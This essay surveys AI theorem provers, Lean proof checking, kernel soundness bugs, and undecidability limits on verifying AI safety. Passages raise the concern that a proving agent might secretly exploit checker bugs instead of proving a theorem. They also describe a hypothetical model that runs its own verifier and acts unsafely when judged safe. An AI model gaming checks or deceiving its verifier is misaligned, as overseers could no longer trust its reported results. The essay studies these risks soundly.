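AI proved the hypothesis within months of the 650 failed ideas, so those failures did not show that it was out of AI's reach. Anthropic's own statement concerned only the techniques Claude had used. It may have been right, since Alpöge traces the November proof to a different source, an argument by Stepanov that settles an analogue of the hypothesis.

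Broader predictions have not held up well. In February 2026, after AI systems attempted ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof, *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reported the verdict that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". OpenAI (2026) believed at the time that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem.

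A failed attempt tests only one model, with one budget and one set of approaches, so it is weak evidence about what a better model will do, particularly while models are improving this quickly. Only a proof can show that no method will ever settle a question. But the success on the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that other famous questions will soon be settled too, because to judge that we need to know how often AI provers fail.

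### How often do AI provers succeed?

Companies tend to announce the problems their systems solve and say less about those they fail to solve. The table lists some cases where the number of attempted problems is known.

| Problems | Tried | Solved | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal statements of Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | a few hundred dollars per problem | Tsoukalas and colleagues |
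| Conjectures about number sequences | 492 | 44 | – | Tsoukalas and colleagues |
| Selected hard Erdős conjectures, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | up to $300 per attempt | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| The same 68, with repeated attempts | 68 | 5 | over $220,000 in total | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372 groups of results | about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | TechSpot, OpenAI |

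OpenAI's model solved about 9% of the problems it attempted, if each group in the October release counts as one solved problem. The figure is rough because a group can cover several problems and OpenAI has since withdrawn some of the results.

The rates also depend on which problems people choose. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the Erdős problems that AI systems solved in January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. One of them had appeared in a 2012 test for selecting China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses an AI screening of 700 Erdős problems that produced 13 successes, and warns against reading this as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions the AI found in existing literature, and some of the 700 may not have been open.

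In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) fixed the list of problems in advance to get a fairer test. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, picked 68 conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved three more.

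One of the five was a 1931 conjecture by Erdős about sets of *n* whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős suspected that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

These figures date from September 2026, and OpenAI describes the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as significantly more capable than Astra. Requiring formal proofs can also lower the scores, since a model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before writing it in Lean.

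### Searching through cases and searching for ideas

The SAT searches for Schur's sums and Pythagorean triples each checked a finite list of cases, so people could roughly estimate in advance how much computation they would need.

Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem was different because Wiles and others had already supplied the ideas, and Claude used the computation to write them out. This took a lot of text, but a human expert could have predicted most of the steps.

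For Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, AI systems had to find ideas, and the cost of doing so is much harder to predict. When Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra repeatedly, it solved one conjecture in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271. It solved two others in only one of three attempts. On 56 more, it made 172 attempts and solved nothing, and nobody can say whether more attempts would succeed or how many it would take.

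An idea can also cover infinitely many cases. Heule's search settled Schur's problem for five colours but not for six, while Alpöge's proof covers every zero of the zeta function. More computing can still help to find ideas, because it allows more attempts and lets more agents share what they learn. But we can't attribute the success of OpenAI's 10,000 agents to the amount of computing alone, because they also had a better model than earlier efforts, a solution to a related problem and people directing them.

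### Does the library need to hold the concepts already?

The questions that AI provers have settled all have exact statements, and most use definitions that mathematicians agreed on long ago. Adamczewski and Bloom could include only conjectures that they could state with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. Contributors to an open collection had already written formal statements for 50 of the 68 conjectures.

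Mathlib lacked much of the theory needed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Claude built it along the way, including parts of number theory that Buzzard had expected to spend years on. So a prover can succeed even when the library lacks the theory it needs, but the proof will cost more. A prover with a $300 budget may spend it all on rebuilding a standard result from the literature and never reach the new part of its argument.

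Existing human work helped in most of these cases. The August result on zeros combined published papers, the Navier–Stokes proof used a known approach, and Alpöge built on an old argument and years of preparation. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that experts may need time to tell which parts are new. They also point out that their test measures only how well AI solves problems, and that in much of research mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it.

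Provers can build a great deal of missing theory once they have a statement to prove. In all of these cases people had already supplied the statement, but for many questions about AI systems nobody has written one yet, so the record is limited evidence about AI safety.

### Should people formalize everything as fast as possible?

Hales reports that Jared Lichtman launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project on September 8, 2026, to translate "all known math into formal code". Supporters of fast formalization expect it to uncover mistakes in published papers and save referees work. Anthropic says formal proofs may also be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with what AI produces. Formalization is also getting cheaper. In one small experiment, Anthropic researchers needed three days and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize a theorem about writing odd numbers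 as sums of three primes.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five other experienced formalizers (2026) support formalizing nearly all of mathematics but object to the rush. They argue that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. Their main example is a project to formalize the best packing of spheres in eight dimensions. Math Inc.'s AI finished a proof before the project team did. The team tried to clean up the AI's code but found it easier to discard it and write their own, still with a lot of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also expect Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem and the code is not designed for reuse.

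Their objection is convincing for well-established mathematics, where a library is meant to help people write later proofs. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026), a study of nine Lean projects, also supports it. The objection is weaker when people mainly want to know whether something is true. Avigad and colleagues accept that the formal proof mattered for Navier–Stokes, because hardly anyone could follow the written one.

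AI may also get better at cleaning up its own proofs, as the shortened Riemann proof suggests, although a shorter proof isn't necessarily easier for other people to build on. In September, Buzzard told Anthropic that AI-written formal proofs were now "robust enough to be built upon", and Claude's agents did build thousands of theorems on top of one another. But anyone else who wants to use those theorems has to work with code that, by Buzzard's measurement, takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, even on a machine with 96 cores.

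## How do we know a machine-made proof is right?

A person who read one line per second without a break would need more than six months to get through the 17 million lines that prove the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody will check such a proof by reading it. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask instead, about any Lean proof but particularly about one written by AI:

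1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

### Matching the statement

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is different from *cⁿ*. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the mistake is easy to miss. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed, and compiling a statement doesn't check whether it is true.

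Anyone who tried to prove this version would soon notice the mistake. Accidentally making a statement too easy is more dangerous. If the statement required *a* to be both smaller and larger than *b*, no numbers would meet that condition. The statement would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof that has nothing to do with Fermat.

When a statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, which experts have reviewed, a mathematician who knows Lean can usually check it by reading a few lines. Other statements require much more reading. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The meaning of its formal statement depends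 on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. These include definitions of the "sporadic" groups, which belong to none of the general families, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of one of the sporadic groups described the wrong group, the list would be missing a group that exists, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But a definition that let in too many groups would only make the theorem easier to prove, so someone still has to read the 5,600 lines.

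OpenAI's October release included 290 results with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from section 5. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. Still, a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that a computer had confirmed the conjecture.

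A written proof can also differ from the formal proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a proof into Lean is counted as successful once Lean accepts the result, even if the AI changed the argument. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, this mismatch is no reason to doubt the theorem, because the Lean proof does not depend on the written one. But it matters to anyone who wants to build on the written argument, because Lean has not checked those steps.

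### What compiling leaves open

When someone compiles a Lean file, Lean fills in the details that the author left out and passes each finished proof to the kernel. Compiling a very large proof is difficult. Buzzard put Claude's code for Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. The computer then ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that he could not judge the proof until the code compiled, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

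If a theorem compiles, Lean's editor shows blue check marks next to it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, warns that these marks appear even if an earlier lemma still contains a "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. It advises users to have Lean list the theorem's axioms, which are the statements its proof assumes. Lean has three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice, familiar from ordinary mathematics. A missing proof shows up on the list as an extra axiom.

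*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why this list matters. It presents a tiny, meaningless "proof" that received blue check marks. The proof used native evaluation, a shortcut in which Lean runs a compiled program and accepts the answer without having the kernel do the calculation. The program had a bug in a function that cuts out pieces of text. The kernel worked as intended, and anyone who listed the axioms could have spotted the trick, because each use of native evaluation adds an axiom.

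Malicious code can also change Lean's notation, so that a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem means something else. It can even run programs during compilation that interfere with Lean itself. The official guide recommends using a tool called comparator to check any proof that might be malicious, and it counts unreviewed AI-written proofs among these.

To use comparator, someone trustworthy writes a "challenge" file, which contains the statement with "sorry" in place of a proof. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data, which cannot run code. It then checks that the submitted theorem, including every definition it uses, is identical to the one in the challenge, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms. Finally, it passes the exported proof to one or more kernels.

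With this procedure, people have much less to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that people wrote only one line of Lean for the project, the statement of the goal. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* adds that the proof uses only the three standard axioms and that comparator matched its statement with Mathlib's. *FLT* reports that Buzzard also ran comparator and the proof passed.

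A reader can trust the final theorem without reading the 29,511 theorems that Claude proved along the way. A misstated intermediate theorem either has no proof or is a different true statement, which may be useless but cannot make the final theorem false. The agents wrote several false intermediate statements. Other agents usually checked each statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught the false ones early, which saved effort.

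### Bugs in the kernel

All these checks assume that the kernel rejects invalid proofs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's proof contained no "sorry", and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

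*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains what went wrong. Lean users can build new data types out of existing ones, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel checks such a definition by constructing a simpler, auxiliary version of it. If the original had a parameter that none of its parts used, the auxiliary version omitted it, and the kernel never checked the expression the user had supplied for it. An invalid expression there was enough to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

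Nanoda did check that place, but it had an unrelated bug. Its developers had fixed this bug a week before the report about Lean, but Kumar had used an older version. The invalid proof passed both checkers because Lean's kernel skipped an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Comparator gave no protection by itself, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), because the invalid proof also passed when Lean's kernel checked the exported version.

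Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, uses this episode to criticize storing complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that the spare has broken down too. Paulson also knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had let through.

Two days later, de Moura reported evidence on the other side. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. People found these mistakes by looking for them, so Paulson may still be right that no independent checker has exposed a false theorem that mathematicians believed. But an independent checker clearly makes cheating harder, since Kumar's proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in outdated software. The protection is weaker when checkers share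 code. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author, Mario Carneiro, had modelled that part on the kernel.

AI has made these bugs easier to find. Breitner recalls that people found very few serious ones for years, until powerful AI models arrived in 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records, for example, that Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some people began to worry that an AI agent told to prove a hard theorem might secretly look for a bug instead. Breitner had not seen any agent try this without being asked to, but the concern was one reason to develop more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection, now has 36 checkers.

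### A checker with its own proof

Each of these checkers could still have bugs, so Breitner wanted one that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. The first attempt was a version of nanoda that used set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, to justify every step it took. Users would have had good reason to trust each proof it accepted. But the extra justification made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner gave it up after a few weeks.

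Its successor, con-leche, needs no such justification at each step, because a single proof covers the whole checker. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets Lean in set theory. Each statement corresponds to a set, and each proof of the statement to a member of that set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, which has no members. Everything con-leche accepts fits this interpretation, so it can't accept a proof of a contradiction. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

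A proved checker changes the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. Con-leche removes a large part of that base, the assumption that the checker has no programming mistakes like the one behind Kumar's "disproof". It also answers doubts about whether Lean's logical rules are consistent, as long as set theory is consistent.

The set theory has to be slightly stronger than the usual one. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory remains consistent after adding infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proved that Lean's logic and this stronger set theory also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Someone who trusts this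 set theory therefore has no extra reason to distrust Lean's logic on questions about prime numbers.

Con-leche's proof covers neither the compiler that turns its code into a running program nor the support code that runs alongside it, so a bug in either could still make the checker give a wrong result. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to occur in Rust's as well, so running both checkers gives good protection against such bugs.

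The official kernel, which people had reason to doubt, checked con-leche's own proof. A kernel bug would matter only if that proof happened to depend on it, and other checkers can examine the proof too. Users also have to trust comparator, its sandbox and the computer's hardware. Like every other checker, con-leche can confirm only the formal statement it receives.

### The Riemann proof, question by question

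Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis eight days after Buzzard's post, and the Lean community used the four questions to check it.

Mathlib already contained the formal statement that every complex zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, unless it is a negative even number (a "trivial" zero) or 1. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement before there was a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's code.

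Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the checks with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and published the results the same day. He reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of other people compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof.

To answer the third question, volunteers wrote a challenge file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar tool built into con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Sutherland found that the proof used only the three standard axioms. The copies of Mathlib's files were also byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so no one had secretly changed a definition.

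The remaining question was whether the proof itself, which took up about 62 gigabytes when exported, was valid. The table shows the main checks. A thread is one stream of work on a processor.

| Checker | Computing | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoda | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | accepted | Sutherland |
| con-leche, newest version | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | accepted | Sutherland |
| lean4lean, file by file | about 5 hours after compilation ended | accepted | Sutherland |
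| Official kernel, exported proof | one thread, unfinished on the first evening | accepted by the next day | Sutherland, Lean and Mathlib communities |

A few checks did not succeed at first, but none found a mistake in the proof. Five files exceeded lean4lean's standard limit on the number of steps and passed once Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron included with Lean at the time could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition it used. The newest con-leche supported that kind of definition and accepted the proof, and con-ron had also accepted it by the next day. Anyone can repeat the con-leche check on a machine with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

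### What still needs a reader

Machines did almost all the work on the last three questions, and someone who knows no number theory could rerun the programs. The first question was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because people had already written and reviewed the definitions.

Whether a formal statement matches the written claim can be the hardest question, even for small proofs. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files on a website written by AI. Two files had stopped compiling under newer versions of Lean, but once they compiled again, six kernels accepted all 26. Yet when AI agents compared the website's text with the formal statements, they found 13 places where the text claimed more than the files proved. The kernels could not have detected this because they don't take the text as input.

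AI agents did the reading in that audit, so a reader does not have to be human. But when an AI concludes that an English sentence and a formal statement mean the same thing, it produces no certificate that another program could check, as nanoda checks a proof. Bastounis and colleagues even argue that no algorithm can resolve all the ambiguities of written mathematics.

People can make the final statement manageable to read by keeping it short and building it from definitions that many others have already examined. This worked for Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, but Mathlib has no definition of "harmful advice" to use in a theorem about a chatbot.

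## Which questions can no amount of computation decide?

Some classes of questions are undecidable, even if people could write a perfect formal definition of terms like "harmful advice", which means that no algorithm halts with the right answer for every question in the class. Better AI can't change this, because an AI system is itself a program.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The best-known undecidable problem is whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Suppose a program *H* could always predict this correctly. Someone could then write a program *D* that takes the code of any program *p* and uses *H* to predict whether *p* stops when given its own code as input. *D* runs forever if *H* predicts that *p* stops, and stops if *H* predicts that *p* runs forever. When *D* is given its own code, it does the opposite of what *H* predicts. *H* is therefore wrong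 about *D*, so no program can predict correctly in every case.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every non-trivial property that depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, where non-trivial means that some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property, and let *q* be a program that has it. (If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) To find out whether a program *M* halts on an input *i*, we can write a new program that first runs *M* on *i*, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like *q*. If *M* halts, the new program has the property. If *M* runs forever, so does the new program on every input, and it lacks the property. A method that could always decide the property could therefore decide halting, which is impossible.

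"Sometimes gives harmful advice" is a property of this kind once someone has defined harm, but "has fewer than a thousand lines of code" is not, because it concerns how the program is written. Anyone can check it by counting the lines.

Both theorems are about classes of programs. A program that prints "hello" and stops obviously halts, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that it never gives harmful advice.

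### What Gödel's theorems forbid

A single statement can be out of reach in a different sense, because a particular set of axioms may neither prove nor refute it. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that such statements exist for every consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. His second theorem shows that no such system can prove its own consistency.

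The first theorem is closely linked to the halting problem. Suppose a system proved only true statements and could always prove either that a given program halts or that it doesn't. A computer could then decide whether any program halts by going through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one of the two.

No complete list of axioms can exist from which a computer could derive every mathematical truth. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, describes this as the end of the hope for a mathematical "theory of everything". But Gödel's theorems do not show that a given open problem is unprovable. Until a proof using only Lean's three standard axioms appeared in November 2026, nobody could rule out that the Riemann hypothesis could not be settled from the usual axioms. A stronger system may also prove a statement that a weaker one can't.

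The second theorem also explains why the proof behind con-leche, the verified checker for Lean, had to rely on a strong set theory. If Lean's logic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system can prove anything.

### Busy beaver numbers

The busy beaver numbers show where these limits begin to matter. They concern Turing machines, very simple computers that read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape. For each of its states, a machine has one rule for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1. Each rule either halts the machine or sets what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine with *n* states that eventually halts when started on a tape of 0s.

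Tibor Radó introduced these numbers in 1962 as a simple example of something no program can compute. If a program could compute BB(*n*) for every *n*, it could decide whether each of these machines halts by running the machine for BB(*n*) steps. A machine still running after that would never stop. People can still work out individual values.

In September 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024, an online collaboration finished proving that no other five-state machine halts later. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which is written in Coq and decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The result was the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years.

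The list of machines is finite, as in the searches for Schur's sums, but whether each machine halts is a question about infinitely many steps. Running a machine can show that it halts, but showing that it never halts requires finding a reason, such as a pattern on the tape that keeps repeating.

For six states, some of these reasons are hard to find. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 608 machines were still undecided on October 30, 2026, counting equivalent machines once. One of them is Antihydra, which a contributor called mxdys reported in June 2024. In effect, it starts with 8 and keeps adding half the current number, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

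If odd and even numbers keep turning up about equally often, like heads and tails in coin tosses, the machine will almost certainly never halt. BusyBeaverWiki calls such machines "probviously" (probably and obviously) non-halting, but nobody has a proof. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, whose simple rule also depends on whether each number is odd or even. *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* describes the question as apparently beyond every known mathematical technique. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* explains that determining a busy beaver number requires solving the problem behind every such machine of that size.

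Waiting for the machines to halt won't settle BB(6) either. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt, which mxdys found in June 2025, runs for more steps than the value of a tower of tens (10^10^10^…) whose height is the value of a second such tower. The second tower's height is the value of a third, which has about eight tens. As Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) points out, such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

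Still, BB(6) may be difficult rather than impossible to determine. No theorem rules out a proof of whether Antihydra halts, and AI systems have already helped to decide many of the other six-state machines.

If standard set theory (Zermelo–Fraenkel, or ZF) is consistent, it can't determine the busy beaver number BB(*n*) for large enough *n*. The proof uses a Turing machine that goes through all ZF proofs and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF can't prove this, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. Suppose the machine has *n* states. If ZF could prove the value of BB(*n*), it could also prove that the machine is still running after that many steps, and so never halts. The same argument applies to every later busy beaver number.

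In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZF cannot settle. It has 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine of this kind had 432 states at the start of October 2026 and 215 by October 21. That drop took four improvements, and AI helped make or formalize three of them. Aaronson has conjectured that the smallest possible machine of this kind has at most 20 states.

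| States | What people know about BB(*n*) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 47,176,870, with a proof checked in Coq |
| 6 | Unknown, with 608 machines undecided on October 30, 2026 |
| 7 to 214 | Unknown, and nobody has shown whether ZF can determine the values |
| 215 or more | ZF cannot determine the value, if its theorems are true |

Stronger axioms would help with some machines. For example, adding the axiom "ZF is consistent" makes it easy to prove that the 215-state machine never halts. But the stronger system also can't decide whether some machine with a different number of states halts.

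### Does Rice's theorem make verified AI impossible?

Some researchers conclude from these theorems that nobody can verify advanced AI. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a truly general AI system can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to it and better engineering can't make it verifiably safe.

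*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an AI model built to fool its verifier. The model contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. If the verdict is "safe", the model does something unsafe, and if the verdict is "unsafe", it behaves safely. No verifier can correctly judge the model built to fool it, for the same reason that *H* could not judge *D*.

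Steve Omohundro's reply to the halting argument is that developers can design their systems to be verifiable, so they don't need a verifier that judges every possible system correctly. For example, they can use a programming language in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions. Every program in that language halts, so the halting problem doesn't arise.

A verifier can also approve only the programs it has a proof for and reject the rest. It will reject some safe programs, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem only excludes a verifier that always answers and is never wrong in either direction. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to run only software that carries a proof works this way. It builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s. Hardware that enforced the proposal would reject the model that contains its own verifier.

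Melo and colleagues draw much the same conclusion from their own result. They point out that developers can build infinitely many provably safe systems by starting with components they have proved safe and combining them in ways that preserve safety. They also describe a filter that checks each output of a model and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The filter works for any model that always halts, as long as someone can write a program that recognizes unacceptable outputs.

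This reply refutes the claim that verified AI is logically impossible. It doesn't show that a verifiable system can be as capable as today's commercial systems, which are trained rather than designed to make proofs easy. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect that powerful programs with safety proofs will generally not be neural networks, because language models look too messy to verify easily. Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether people can build competitive systems that they can verify, which is an engineering question.

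### A fixed network is a finite object

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single neural network with fixed weights, because such a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, to finite precision, and so always halts. Melo and colleagues note that if its input is *L* bits long, there are only 2ᴸ possible inputs, and running the network on all of them will decide whether it ever gives an unacceptable output. A network that reads black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels has 65,536 possible inputs, which a laptop could try in moments. A language model has far too many possible inputs to try in practice, but enough computation would still decide the question in principle.

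In principle, the same is true of a whole computer cut off from the outside world. With *M* bits of memory, it has at most 2*ᴹ* states. If it runs for more than 2*ᴹ* steps without halting, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but objects that a useful guarantee has to hold for every finite configuration the system might run on. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement is true in all finite structures. But this theorem, too, is about a whole class of statements, so someone may still prove that a particular program is safe on computers of every size, just as one can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even. A developer may also need a guarantee only for the machines in one data centre.

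Tegmark and Omohundro use finiteness to argue for the opposite conclusion. They start from Gödel's *completeness* theorem, by which every statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they argue, a safety property that has no proof must be able to fail in some way, which a powerful AI system may find. This is correct for a closed, finite system, because a complete list of its possible runs would be a proof. But the list may be far too long to produce, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system has a flaw. The argument fails for machines with endless tapes. If ZF is consistent, the 215-state machine never halts, even though ZF contains no proof of this.

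### Where undecidability returns

Developers rarely use a network on its own. A language model produces one token at a time until it produces a special marker that ends the text. It may never produce that marker, so developers set a maximum length. To build an agent, they put the model inside another loop, in which it acts, reads the results and acts again. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent can run forever even if the model inside it always halts. They propose another counter, which forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

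Undecidability returns when neither steps nor memory is limited. If an agent can store unlimited data in files, even a small, fixed network can carry out the rules of any Turing machine, using the files as its tape. Rice's theorem then applies to the class of all such agents.

Tools cause the same difficulty, because an agent's behaviour can depend on any program it runs. Suppose a user tells an agent to run Antihydra and delete the company's database if the program halts. Nobody knows whether the database would be safe on a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer would run out of memory before Antihydra could halt, because the program's numbers keep growing, but a verifier can't rely on a fixed memory limit if the agent can rent more storage. Engineers can avoid the problem by removing the agent's permission to delete the database, so it no longer matters whether Antihydra halts.

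An agent may also change its own code. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will preserve a given safety property. The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property, that of staying as safe after the change as before. It assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The result therefore doesn't cover a rule designed never to do this, such as one that accepts a change only with a proof that the new version is safe.

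Gumbau Mezquita goes further and concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. That doesn't follow. A chess program could rewrite its strategy every night, while a separate program that it can't alter blocks every illegal move. The system would keep changing, yet engineers could prove that it will never make an illegal move.

### The Löbian obstacle

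A different difficulty arises if an AI system takes an action only when it can prove from a set of axioms, *T*, that the action is safe. Suppose it considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it tries to prove in general that whatever the successor proves from *T* is true. In 2013, while studying how AI systems could safely modify themselves, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained why it can't prove this and called the problem the Löbian obstacle.

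The name comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If *T* can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* can already prove *S*. So *T* can prove this conditional only for statements that it can also prove outright. If *T* could prove the conditional for every statement, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", and add "*S* is false" to *T* as an axiom. The enlarged system then proves that *T* does not prove *S*. It therefore proves its own consistency, because a contradiction between *T* and "*S* is false" would give a proof of *S* from *T*. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do this, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. Therefore *T* proves *S*.

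The obstacle arises when the original system must trust its successor's proofs in general, before seeing them. If the successor presents a proof that a particular action is safe, the original system can check the proof and reach the same conclusion. It could therefore approve each action separately, but then it could never hand over control, and it would have to keep up with a faster successor.

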